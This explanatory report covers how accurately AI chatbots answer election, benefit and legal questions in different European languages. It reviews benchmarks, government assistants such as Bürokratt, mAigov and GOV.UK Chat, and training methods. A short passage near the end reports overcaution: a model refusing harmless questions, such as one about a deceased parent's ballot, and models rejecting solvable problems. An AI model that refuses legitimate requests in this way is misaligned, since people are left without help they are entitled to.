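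A chatbot can help voters without choosing a party for them. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people who don't understand a statement in a voting advice application often click an answer at random, whereas a chatbot can explain the terms. In his team's study, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. Wahl.Chat, which researchers launched before the 2025 German election, answers questions about party positions from the manifestos and tells users when a manifesto doesn't cover the point. Mixtral reached 91% under similar conditions, though Chalkidis found that an automatic search of manifestos often missed the relevant passage.

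A voting aid built on a chatbot model can still be unreliable. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, AI-generated voting aids gave false information in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen, and some recommended parties that didn't exist or weren't standing there. One of them, keus.nl, ran on Anthropic's Claude and was taken offline by its maker. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker* (2026), the interior minister told parliament that talks with chatbot companies had begun, partly because of the data protection authority's report, but that no Dutch body yet had the power to act against an unreliable AI voting aid.

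## Benefits, public services and legal rights

Benefit rules depend on personal circumstances far more than voting rules do, and receiving one benefit often affects entitlement to another. People rarely know which details matter, so they leave them out of their questions. A wrong answer about eligibility can cost someone money they were due, or leave them in debt if the authority later reclaims a payment. It can also use up the few weeks they may have to appeal.

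### How one missing condition reverses an answer

The Sure Start Maternity Grant is a fairly simple benefit, a single payment of £500 from the British government. Suppose a woman in Leeds and a woman in Glasgow both receive Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, and each asks a chatbot whether she can get the grant.

| Condition | Leeds | Glasgow |
|---|---|---|
| Receives a qualifying benefit | yes | yes |
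| Is expecting a first child | yes | yes |
| Claims no later than six months after the birth | yes | yes |
| Lives in England, Wales or Northern Ireland | yes | no |
| Result | £500 | no grant |

If a chatbot lists the first three conditions and omits the last, it says nothing false and gives the woman in Leeds the right answer, but the woman in Glasgow wrongly concludes that she qualifies. She should apply for Scotland's Best Start Grant, which has the same six-month limit after the birth. If she applies late for the wrong grant, she may learn of the mistake only after the deadline for the right one.

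If both women already have a child, the one in Leeds normally gets nothing, but the one in Glasgow can still get a smaller Scottish payment.

Each condition for a benefit is another chance for a chatbot to make a mistake. If it gets each one right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get every condition right 81% of the time for a benefit with four conditions (0.95⁴) and 60% of the time for one with ten. The best reply to a short question is often to ask for a missing detail, such as where the person lives.

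### The Open Data Institute's test

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on questions about British public services, all in English. The test was done for the Open Data Institute, a London non-profit, which plans to add Welsh. That would make it possible to compare the models' answers to the same questions in both languages.

The researchers collected text from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the government's website. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions and reference answers from this text, imitating the style of posts in online forums. This produced 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on subjects from benefits to driving licences. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* cites the full 22,066, but the researchers put only 7,355 of the questions to seven of the models, and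 500 to each of the four ChatGPT models. The models answered without searching the web.

A classifier first set aside the refusals. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then split each remaining answer into single claims and checked whether the reference answer supported them. The score combines two measures:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference answer (at most 1)

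score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This formula can give a high score to an answer with the kind of omission that misleads the woman in Glasgow. Suppose the reference answer contains five facts: the amount of the grant and its four conditions. A chatbot makes ten claims, nine of which restate or spell out the amount and the first three conditions. Its precision is 0.9 and its recall is capped at 1, so it scores 0.95, although it omits the fourth condition, which is where the grant is available.

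The results below are for questions asked without sample answers. The last column shows how many more claims the model made than the reference answer had facts.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Refusals | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
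| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

The medians are higher than the means because most answers were good and a minority were very poor. For ChatGPT 5.2, the published figures imply that three quarters of the answers scored at least 0.86 and the rest averaged less than 0.5. Each of the four ChatGPT means is based on 500 questions and has a margin of error of about 0.03 either way, so their order may be due to chance.

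An accurate answer can get a low score, because any claim missing from the short reference answer counts as unsupported. The reference answers also have faults. In one published example, a refund normally takes three weeks "but it can take up to 10 days". Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, leaving nearly all of the collection unchecked.

Some of the errors were serious. According to the Open Data Institute, Qwen3 32B wrongly listed the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland when answering a pregnant woman. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without requesting its legal form, which determines which return is due and when. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could have led a parent into needless legal costs.

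Answers were typically long. Claude's contained almost 17 more claims than the reference answers, some in tables or only loosely related to the question. Even so, its mean score implies that the judging model accepted at least three quarters of its claims on average. The reference answers were only about 500 characters long, so probably either Claude repeated many facts or the judging model was lenient.

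The institute warns that models became less accurate when researchers made them more concise by showing each one three sample answers. Six models then made fewer claims, and five of the six scored lower, but three of those five dropped by only about one point. This is weak evidence that brevity itself causes errors.

The chatbots rarely refused to answer. The classifier wrongly labelled about one valid answer in 150 as a refusal, and only Kimi K2's refusal rate was clearly above that error rate. Unlike the 2023 audit of Bing Chat, this test counted an answer with a disclaimer as an answer. The Open Data Institute argues that "no advice is better than bad advice", but that depends on whether the person has a better source, as the rule for answering or refusing shows.

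The institute also concludes that smaller, cheaper models are often good enough for public services, but this may not hold outside English. Llama 3.1 8B came third in the institute's test, though the ranking was based partly on scores generated by Llama itself. On Romanou and colleagues' exam questions about national rules, it answered 36.9% correctly in the original language, compared with 66.5% for the best open model, Gemma 4 31B. A government that chose a small model based on the British evidence could get much worse answers in Estonian or Greek.

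### Legal questions in other languages

Research on elections covers far more languages. Democracy Reporting International tested voting questions in ten languages in 2024, and ISD marked nearly 2,000 answers in 2026 to compare English and Spanish. The legal tests described here mostly use exam questions or text-processing tasks, which differ from the questions a tenant or benefit claimant would ask. None of them measured the accuracy of social security or immigration advice in a smaller European language.

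*LEXam* (2025) contains English and German questions from 340 law exams. With four answer choices, Gemini got 75.2% right in English and 64.9% in German. With 32 choices, it got 49.6% and 27.6%, so the gap grew from 10 to 22 percentage points as guessing and elimination became less useful.

However, the questions may not have been equally hard in the two languages. Gemini also scored 75.2% on interdisciplinary law, compared with 55.2% on public law. If most of the English questions were on interdisciplinary law and most of the public law questions were in German, the difference in subject could explain much of the gap between the languages. The public law score matters more for benefit claimants because public law covers social security and immigration rules.

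*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three models in English and Arabic on two data protection laws, the EU's GDPR and its Saudi counterpart. This design separates the effect of the question's language from the effect of which country's law it concerns. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Arabic | About EU law | About Saudi law |
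|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 63% | 58% | 89% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS | 55% | 64% | 91% | 32% |
| Gemini | 76% | 65% | 93% | 46% |

On average, results differed by about 2 percentage points between languages and about 55 between laws. The models invented citations in 38% to 53% of answers about Saudi law, but in no more than 8% of answers about EU law. Asking in English didn't solve the problem, because the models seemed to know little about the Saudi law in either language.

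The same could easily apply to an Estonian tenancy rule, since far less has been written about it than about the GDPR. But Arabic is a major world language, so this result doesn't show that the language of the question would matter as little in Estonian or Maltese.

Models seem to have less difficulty when they are given the legal text. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 200 legal texts in each of six languages and asked it for key phrases. A second model rated the results, and the ratings were fairly even across English, French, Swedish, Greek, Bulgarian and Maltese. Picking out key phrases is much easier than applying a rule to someone's circumstances, and Google has since replaced that model. Still, the result suggests that finding the right Maltese page may be harder for a chatbot than reading it.

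Questions about national law can't simply be translated from an English test, because the law differs between countries. *LegalBench.PT* (2025) therefore used GPT-4o to turn exams from a leading Portuguese law school into 4,723 questions in 31 areas of law. A smaller country could do the same, though exams test what law students should know, and the public is more likely to ask practical questions, such as how to get a rental deposit back.

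How testers mark answers can matter as much as which questions they ask. For *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 questions in English about tenancy law in New South Wales, Australia. Two legal experts marked the answers to 300 of them. They checked whether each answer reached the right conclusion, and also whether it used the right law, mentioned every condition that could change the outcome and cited sources that supported it.

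Llama 3.1 8B, using retrieved legal texts, reached the right conclusion 82.3% of the time, but only 58.7% of its answers met the full standard. At least 23.6% of its answers therefore had the right conclusion but weren't safe for a tenant to rely on. The experts found a serious failure in 20.7% of cases, such as an unsupported deadline or a rule from the wrong jurisdiction.

The researchers then added safeguards step by step, including checks that a source applied to the tenant's situation and that it supported each claim. The final version could also ask for a missing fact, decline to answer or refer the user to a person. Accuracy hardly changed, at 84.0%, while the rate of serious failures fell to 5.7%. A test in Estonian or Greek that counted only correct conclusions would miss most of an improvement like this.

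### Assistants run by governments

Some governments offer their own assistants, which search official text instead of the whole web. These are much less likely to find another country's rules or an old forum post.

Estonia's Bürokratt is a network of chatbots on the websites of public bodies, including the tax, health insurance and police authorities. Staff originally had to teach each chatbot a fixed set of questions and answers, which was difficult in a country of 1.3 million people. "Many agencies simply don't receive many requests," the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, told Computer Weekly.

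The newer version uses a language model that retrieves its answers from sources each agency selects, so it needs no such training. In September 2025, it was running on one agency's website and more than ten other agencies were testing it, according to Liutkevičius (2025, *Läbipaistvad ja privaatsed TI-assistendid riigisüsteemides*). Liutkevičius, who heads a government AI unit, says that answering only from the agency's data avoids hallucinations. It should reduce them, but a model can still misread a correct page or leave out a condition.

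Bürokratt's first languages were Estonian, Russian and English. RIA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the state authority that runs the service, says that it understands everyday Estonian and passes users to a member of staff when it cannot help. By March 2026, Bürokratt covered 22 public service environments, according to the OECD's *Burokratt* (2025), a policy database entry that the OECD has since updated. The entry says that Estonia monitors how many questions receive correct answers, but gives no figure. Apolitical's *Bürokratt* also found few published measures of results.

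A claim for housing support may involve a municipality, the tax authority and the population register, so a chatbot limited to one agency's pages can answer only part of a question about it. Estonia plans to address this with a central classifier that passes questions between the agencies' assistants. GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’* reports that the government also intends to build a language model adapted to Estonian.

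Greece has a single assistant, mAigov, for the whole state. In January 2024, it searched 1,670 services on the government portal, gov.gr, and 3,296 administrative procedures, and replied in all 24 official EU languages and Albanian, according to the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Press Release of the Ministries of Foreign Affairs and Digital Governance* (2024). In 2026, gov.gr still labelled it a beta version, although it had handled more than 3.9 million chats.

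The available figures on mAigov's quality don't measure its accuracy. The Greek Herald's *mAigov digital assistant now available for Greeks abroad* reports that people asked 56,900 genuine questions in the first three days and that 70% of users found the first answer satisfactory. In the other 30% of cases, about 17,000, users asked for clarification. The 70% may simply be everyone who didn't ask again, which would include people who gave up or believed a wrong answer.

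The British government has published an accuracy figure for its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, which answers only from guidance on the government's website. It launched the assistant in its mobile app in May 2026 (GDS, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) dates the first prototype to July 2023.

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that the assistant's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%. Experts and automated tools judged the answers, counting them as accurate only if they met every standard for published government content. Many of the inaccurate answers addressed only part of the question. The 90% is not comparable with the scores in the Open Data Institute's test, which measure how closely claims match a reference answer. It also can't be applied to the assistants in Estonia or Greece, which use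 other models, languages and source texts.

### Asking in one language about rules in another

Migrants often ask in a large language about the rules of a small country. A Russian speaker in Estonia may get fluent answers about Estonian housing support from a chatbot whose training data includes little about it. The Saudi results suggest that in such cases the scarcity of text about the law matters more than the language of the question. Speakers of regional languages can face both problems, since the model may be weaker in their language and the detailed rules may be written only in the state's main language.

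Chatbots also don't necessarily work equally well for everyone who speaks the same language. When Romanou and colleagues asked about facts specific to particular Spanish-speaking countries, asking in Spanish instead of English helped more than average for Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average for Panama and Uruguay. A good overall result for Russian or Hungarian may also hide poor answers for people who speak it as a minority language.

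Official assistants cover only some of these groups. Bürokratt includes Russian, which serves Estonia's largest minority, and its developers considered Latvian because many of the fishermen who need Estonian permits come from Latvia. AMNA's *Digital assistant mAigov for civil services information now available in 25 languages* gives "What do I need for a residence permit in Greece?" as an example of a question mAigov can answer. EU citizens don't need this permit, but Albanians, the largest group of foreign nationals in Greece, do, and they could ask about it in their own language. mAigov did not support Arabic, Urdu or Ukrainian.

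Migrants also use chatbots to write to the authorities. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) examined real conversations in 65 languages, with English accounting for 60.7% of the conversations. Writing and translation were prominent uses, and the researchers suggest that these uses help people deal with institutions that work mainly in English. They warn that a well-written complaint or application can still contain false information. An official may then act on a statement that the applicant didn't intend and can't read well enough to correct.

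The usual advice to check the source is of little use to someone who can't read it, such as a person who knows only Ukrainian and is given a link to an Estonian page. Machine translation can introduce new errors. The chatbot can make checking easier by giving the benefit's official name alongside the translation. An applicant for Estonia's subsistence benefit could then look for the word *toimetulekutoetus* on the form or show it to an adviser.

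## Training methods that could narrow the gap

A developer can try to narrow the language gap by retraining the model or by changing what it receives with each question. Most experiments so far have used general knowledge, school exams or mathematics, not questions about elections and benefits. Many also used small open models, because outsiders can't freely retrain the ones behind ChatGPT or Gemini.

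### More text in the smaller language

There may be little additional text in smaller languages to train on, which would limit the most obvious remedy. The Latvian company Tilde built TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), the model's training data contained 9.8 billion tokens of distinct Latvian text and 397 billion of English.

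The team repeated text in the smaller languages up to 2.5 times, which raised the Latvian total to 22.9 billion tokens. It also changed the order in which the model saw the data. All languages had roughly equal shares in the first 7.5% and the last 25% of training, and the larger ones dominated only in between.

The team stopped repeating documents at 2.5 passes because models start to memorise them after three or four. Repetition also can't teach a model a rule that the documents don't contain. Even after repetition, Irish had only 0.6 billion tokens.

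The method worked much better for grammar than for knowledge. Two professional editors found fewer than one error per 100 words in TildeOpen's Latvian, compared with three for EuroLLM, a model for all the EU's languages, and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. But on national school exams, TildeOpen answered 66.6% of questions correctly and Gemma 2 answered 71.2%. Fluent Latvian could mislead readers who take it as a sign that the facts are right too.

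Training on Estonian data seems to have taught another model some local facts. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) tested models on Estonian school exams, a board game whose questions are mostly about Estonia, and the case forms of nouns and adjectives. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | School exams | Board game | Case forms |
|---|---|---|---|
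| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7 | 88.9 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 75.5 | 93.4 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 61.0 | 50.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned for Estonian | 57.5 | 58.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 38.5 | 9.9 |

The Estonian version of Llama gained 71 percentage points on case forms and 20 on the board game. Its 3-point gain on the exams, which cover subjects such as physics and chemistry, could be due to chance. The board game is probably the better guide for questions about Estonian public services. The tuned model scored higher on it than the standard Llama with 405 billion parameters (53.0%), but was still 30 points behind Gemini.

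Machine translation can supply almost unlimited extra text, but it keeps the content of the original. An American guide to voter registration, for example, still describes American rules when translated into Latvian. Tilde removed websites with poor machine translations from its data. For a version of TildeOpen that specialises in translation, Tilde used another model to translate news articles originally written in each language into English, then trained TildeOpen to reproduce the originals from the translations. Any awkward wording is therefore in the English input, and the model learns to write from the journalists' own wording.

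Further training on translated text can also damage a model. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B extra training on TED talks in 12 languages. Its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell by 8.8 points in languages from the training set and by 12.0 points in others. All 12 languages were large, and talks are a narrow kind of text, so a broader collection might do less harm.

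Developers can also improve the training text by filtering it. For TildeOpen, Tilde blocked known propaganda sites, including the Pravda network, and removed groups of Russian documents on subjects such as geopolitics, history and war, which made up about 5% of the Russian total. The model should repeat less propaganda, but it may also give less informed answers in Russian on subjects that come up at elections. The filter does not affect what a chatbot finds when it searches the web.

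### Instructions and preferences from native speakers

Post-training relies on example answers and often on preference training, in which a person or another model compares two replies and training makes the preferred one more likely. Native speakers can catch errors that translated examples would pass on to the model, such as a literal translation of a benefit's name that no Estonian office uses.

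Models generate much of this material. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes 10.6 million training examples, 60% of them in English. For many of the examples, the team had several open models write answers and another model choose the best. The new examples raised EuroLLM's score on a general knowledge test in the EU's languages from 61.2 to 65.6. The team changed the questions and the answers together, so it's impossible to tell from the result how much each contributed, or what examples by native speakers would have added.

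Preference training can change how a model converses without teaching it much about a country. Apertus is a Swiss family of open models from universities and a public computing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the largest version after each stage of training. Between the first stage and the last, the model's score for conversational quality rose from 22.6 to 59.4, but its score on questions about Switzerland rose only from 68.5 to 69.8.

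Human raters don't necessarily reward accuracy either. In Lillepalu and Alumäe's study, Estonians who compared replies from 12 models preferred Gemma 2 27B to GPT-4o, although GPT-4o had answered 77% of the board game questions correctly and Gemma only 41%. Most of the replies were to general requests, such as writing tasks, where factual errors matter less. To judge an answer about housing support, raters would need to see the official rule or have experience applying it.

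### Rewards for giving the same answer in every language

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Align to the Pivot* (2026) used a very simple reward for mathematics problems:

- 1 if the answer matches the model's own answer to the English version
- 0.1 if it doesn't match
- 0 if the format is wrong.

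This reward for matching the English answer needs no answer key, so a developer could use it in any language, but it works only if the English answer is right. Suppose a model is asked, "May Russian citizens living in Estonia vote in local elections?" Its English answer is yes, which was true until March 2025. Its Estonian answer is no, because the Estonian newspapers in its training data covered the change at length. The correct Estonian answer earns 0.1, while the outdated one would earn 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards "yes" in Estonian too, until it is wrong in both languages.

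*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) also tests rewarding a model for agreeing with the combined answers from all languages. This reduces dependence on English, but the majority answer can still be wrong.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, adjust probabilities instead of scoring finished answers. For a question in Estonian, their method aims at

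new probability of an answer ∝ p(Estonian) × p(English)^β

where ∝ means "proportional to" and β sets how strongly English influences the result. Take β = 1 and a question with two possible answers. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 40% in Estonian and 80% in English, the products are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the right answer and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the wrong one. The right answer rises to 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or 73%. If the probabilities of the right answer are instead 60% in Estonian and 20% in English, the same calculation lowers it from 60% to 27%.

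On average the method helps, because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so the answer in the language where a model is more confident is usually right. When Liu and colleagues trained models on 12 languages together, accuracy outside English rose by 9.6 points for Qwen 2.5 14B but only 0.5 for Aya Expanse 8B. The method probably won't correct an outdated voting rule, because a model may have seen the rule thousands of times and be very confident in it.

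Von Rad and colleagues tested the same method, consistency training, on two other models and counted how often each gave the same answer in all 12 languages. After training, OLMo 2 7B gave the same answer across languages more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The share of facts it got right in every language rose from 1.7% to 6.4%, and the share with the same wrong answer in every language rose from 1.5% to 4.1%.

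Checking each answer against the truth avoids this. In the reward that von Rad and colleagues propose, each of the 12 languages earns 1 point for the correct option, 0 for a wrong one and −0.5 for a reply that isn't among the options. The model gets 1 more point if all 12 are right:

reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₂ + bonus

One training method gives a model a point for each language in which it answers a question correctly, plus an extra point if it is right in all 12. Correcting the last wrong answer therefore earns two points instead of one. With this reward, Qwen 2.5 7B became 9.4 points more accurate on open-ended questions in languages it had trained on, and 8.2 points more accurate in ten others. The share of facts with the same wrong answer in every language didn't grow. But only 7.7% of facts were right in all 12 languages after training, up from 5.3%, and none of the 12 was a smaller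 European language.

Someone has to supply the correct answers and keep them up to date. The answers in this experiment came from Wikidata, which covers capitals and birthplaces far better than benefit conditions. Each question would also have to name its country. The voting age in national elections is 17 in Greece and 18 in Latvia, so a model that answered "How old must I be to vote?" the same way in Greek and Latvian would be wrong for one group. Liu and colleagues warn against erasing such legitimate differences.

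Rewarding a model for correct answers can also make it stop using the user's language. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), a model trained on Ukrainian mathematics problems shifted towards English until only 0.3% of its words were Ukrainian. Rewarding it for using Ukrainian, or filtering its attempts by language, brought the share back to between 82% and 88%. *Think Natively* (2025) deducts a point whenever the reasoning or the answer leaves the user's language.

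*Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) found that forcing a model to reason in one language can make it less accurate. For a question about benefits, a sensible compromise would be to let the model reason in English and require only the final answer in Ukrainian.

### Training a model to say it doesn't know

To train a model to abstain, developers first ask it questions with known answers, several times each. They then build training examples in which it answers the questions it usually gets right and says "I don't know" to the rest. Since a model can answer a question correctly in English but incorrectly in Latvian, developers need to test it separately in each language.

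Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 questions right in English and 65 in Latvian, and its 35 errors in Latvian include the 15 questions it gets wrong in English. The table shows what would happen in Latvian if the model learned perfectly from its training examples. Abstain accuracy, used in *CausalAbstain* (2025), is the share of questions the model either answers correctly or declines when its answer would be wrong. The score adds 1 point for each right answer and subtracts 3 for each wrong one.

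| Source of the examples | Right | Wrong | Declined | Abstain accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% | −40 |
| Its mistakes in English | 65 | 20 | 15 | 80% | 5 |
| Its mistakes in Latvian | 65 | 0 | 35 | 100% | 65 |

After training on examples based on English, a chatbot still gives 20 wrong answers in Latvian. Abstention training makes the gap less dangerous but does not close it. Even in the best result, Latvian speakers get no answer to 35 questions, compared with 15 for English speakers.

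Models also decline questions they could have answered. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. When the prompt warned of unsolvable problems, Llama-Krikri-8B, a model adapted to Greek, abstained most in Greek, where it recognised more of the unsolvable problems but also rejected more of the solvable ones. Gemma 4 31B and two Qwen3 models recognised unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but wrongly rejected solvable ones more often in French and Greek.

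Training on safe behaviour can have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues report that Apertus refused harmless questions that resemble harmful ones far more often after the later training stages. A voter who asks how to stop a ballot from arriving for a father who has died could easily be refused, because the question resembles an attempt to interfere with someone's vote. Developers could add harmless examples like this in every language and compare refusal rates.

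### Translation and official text

Some methods leave the model as it is. A chatbot can translate the question into English, answer it there and translate the answer back. If the translations are accurate in t₁ and t₂ of cases and the model is right in a share a of its English answers, a rough estimate of the final accuracy is

accuracy through English = t₁ × a × t₂

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in English, and translation is 97% accurate in each direction, translating the question into English and the answer back gives an accuracy of 0.97 × 0.80 × 0.97, or about 75%. That is better than answering directly in Latvian if the model is right 70% of the time that way, but worse if it is right 77% of the time.

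Translating questions into English raised accuracy by 11 points in the Bulgarian test by Diskind and colleagues. But on Romanou and colleagues' exam questions about national rules, the three large commercial models did better in the original language. Translation therefore suits weaker models and questions whose answers are the same everywhere. It is a poor choice for a strong model answering a question about Latvian housing benefit, where it can also blur the legal terms.

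The other option is grounding, which means giving the model an official text and requiring it to answer from it. This helps with both missing and outdated knowledge. Goldman and colleagues' test with Wikipedia passages produced a far larger improvement than any of the training methods above.

TildeOpen answered 84.7% of questions about a supplied passage correctly, ahead of EuroLLM (82.5%) and Gemma 2 (79.5%), although Gemma 2 did better on questions without a passage. If a government assistant always supplies the official page, its model's ability to understand Estonian or Latvian text matters more than how many facts it has stored. The test used short passages and multiple-choice questions, though, and applying a benefit rule to a person's circumstances is harder.

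### European models and their larger competitors

Models built for European languages still score lower on knowledge tests than the best open models from large companies. The table shows the test results, in per cent, that Xu and colleagues published in October 2026. Google makes Gemma and Alibaba makes Qwen.

| Model | General knowledge, many languages | Exams in 44 languages | Questions about Switzerland |
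|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.7 | 78.9 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 83.0 | 77.1 | 74.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 66.5 | 61.6 | 69.8 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 58.2 | 55.3 | 66.3 |

Apertus came closest on Swiss questions, but Gemma beat it even there with fewer than half the parameters. Apertus and EuroLLM each outscore the other in tests by their own developers. On general knowledge in the EU's languages, *EuroLLM-22B* reports 65.6% for its model and 61.7% for the first Apertus 70B, whereas Xu and colleagues report 62.9% for that version of Apertus and 58.2% for EuroLLM. In both reports, EuroLLM scores well below Qwen.

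The European models are often better at translation. Xu and colleagues scored how closely translations from English matched a human version, on a scale up to 100. EuroLLM-22B scored 60.9 in Estonian and 59.0 in Latvian, against 49.3 and 54.5 for Gemma 4 31B. For translation from German into Rumantsch Grischun, the standard written form of Romansh, the small Apertus 1.5 8B scored 65.7 and Gemma 49.3, so deliberate effort can evidently put a small model ahead in a language that large companies neglect. The first Apertus models had already beaten Llama 3.3 70B in six varieties of Romansh, according to *Apertus* (2025).

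Direct comparisons with commercial models are rarer. In the Estonian tests of 2025, EuroLLM-9B was 29 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on school exams and 38 points behind on the board game. A larger European model would have done better, but Google has also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bergmanis and colleagues found a much smaller difference in translation. On a quality scale where 1 is the best possible score, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.842, TildeOpen 0.834 and EuroLLM-22B 0.825.

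Commercial models also lead in Irish. Two Gemini models top the rankings in *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8*, from Údarás na Gaeltachta, the development agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking areas. Gemini 3 Flash ranks above the larger Gemini 3 Pro, so a more expensive model isn't always the better choice for Irish.

Smaller European models can be unreliable in other ways. In Tilde's *Large Language Model (LLM) Error Analysis for Languages of the Baltic States*, half the texts from EuroLLM-9B and the German-led Teuken-7B were useless until the testers changed the default settings. Tilde makes a competing model, and the two tested models are much smaller than current ones.

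For someone who wants an answer about benefits in Estonian, a leading commercial chatbot is probably the safer choice at present. European models have other advantages for a public authority, which can run them on its own computers, inspect much of their training data and supply its own official text.

### Gaps that need a current source

Training can help when a model can state a fact correctly in another language but not in Latvian, or when it refuses to answer questions in Latvian that it answers in English. If an election filter causes the refusal, the company has to change the filter instead.

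Better transfer between languages can't supply a rule that a model has never learned. A developer can add a page stating the rule to the training data, if such a page exists and its publisher allows it. The training data for Apertus excludes pages from websites that have opted out, even if others copied those pages before the opt-out. A ministry that blocks AI companies may therefore keep its own rules out of the model.

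A chatbot needs a current source to answer questions about a rule that changed last month. Tilde used about 1.5 million processor-hours to train TildeOpen on 768 processors, or roughly 80 days if all of them ran without a break. A developer could add a single rule much faster with a short round of extra training, but the next change would require another round.

Training can make a model search whenever a question concerns a deadline, an amount or a candidate, and rely on the page it finds rather than its memory. Developers could teach this in every language at once, and the training would stay useful after the rules change.

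### What it costs

Developers need tests in the language to tell whether any of this has worked, and good tests take a lot of effort to make. To make one from the Estonian board game, researchers scanned 400 cards, had a program read the text and corrected the errors by hand. The Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* now ranks models publicly on six tests. EuroEval's Icelandic leaderboard includes questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from Wikipedia articles, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*. Such questions take little effort to write, but they can contain the model's own mistakes and rarely cover local subjects such as municipal services.

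Translated tests also cost little. In research cited by Lillepalu and Alumäe, however, scores on translated tests correlated less closely with people's judgements (0.47 to 0.49) than scores on tests made for a particular language (0.68).

Qualified annotators are also scarce. The comparison of Latvian and Estonian errors used two editors per language and about 2,100 to 4,000 words from each model. That is enough text to distinguish one error per 100 words from ten, but not to detect a small improvement. Checking answers about benefits would require people who know both the language and the law, and in a country of 1.3 million, many of them already work for the benefits authority.

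Training that improves one language can also make another worse. When Liu and colleagues aligned English and Swahili with equal weight, Swahili gained 2.3 points and English lost 4.8. With weights that protected English, English held steady and Swahili gained 4.2 points.

Some updates made for other purposes lower a model's scores in smaller languages. Accuracy on the Estonian board game fell from 81.6% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 63.8% with Claude Sonnet 4. The small Apertus model improved in Romansh from version 1.0 to 1.5, but its score for translating English into Serbian in Cyrillic script fell from 54.9 to 8.2. The newer version may have begun to answer in the Latin alphabet, which Serbian also uses but which the scoring method would mark as almost entirely wrong.

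## Monitoring accuracy language by language

A company can change the model behind its chatbot at any time, and people outside the company may not notice if the answers in Estonian get worse. Most of the tests described so far ran only once or twice. To catch such a change, someone has to question the same chatbots at regular intervals, in at least two languages, and publish the results for each language.

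### A standing test for one country

Suppose a university in Tallinn tests chatbots' answers about Estonian elections and benefits. The team asks every question in Estonian, Russian and English. Native speakers word each version as people would ask it and make sure all three require the same facts.

The team repeats most of the questions in each round so that it can measure change. It also writes some new questions for each round and keeps them secret until it has collected the answers, because companies can fix the answers to questions they have seen, as Microsoft apparently did with Bing Chat in 2023. If accuracy keeps rising on the old questions but not on the new ones, ordinary users have probably gained little.

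The ground-truth entry for each question gives the current rule, its official source, and the dates when the rule took effect and when someone last checked it. It should also include the previous rule, such as the local voting right that Russian citizens with long-term residence lost in March 2025. A coder who finds the old rule in an answer can then mark it as outdated rather than invented. The entry also lists the details an answer must contain, because omissions accounted for most of the gap between English and Spanish in ISD's American test.

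Native speakers should judge the answers, as journalists did for more than 3,000 answers in the EBU study. Many people in Estonia could judge both the Estonian and the English answers, and having the same person judge both would keep differences in strictness between coders from distorting the comparison as much. A second person should independently code a sample to show how often two coders agree.

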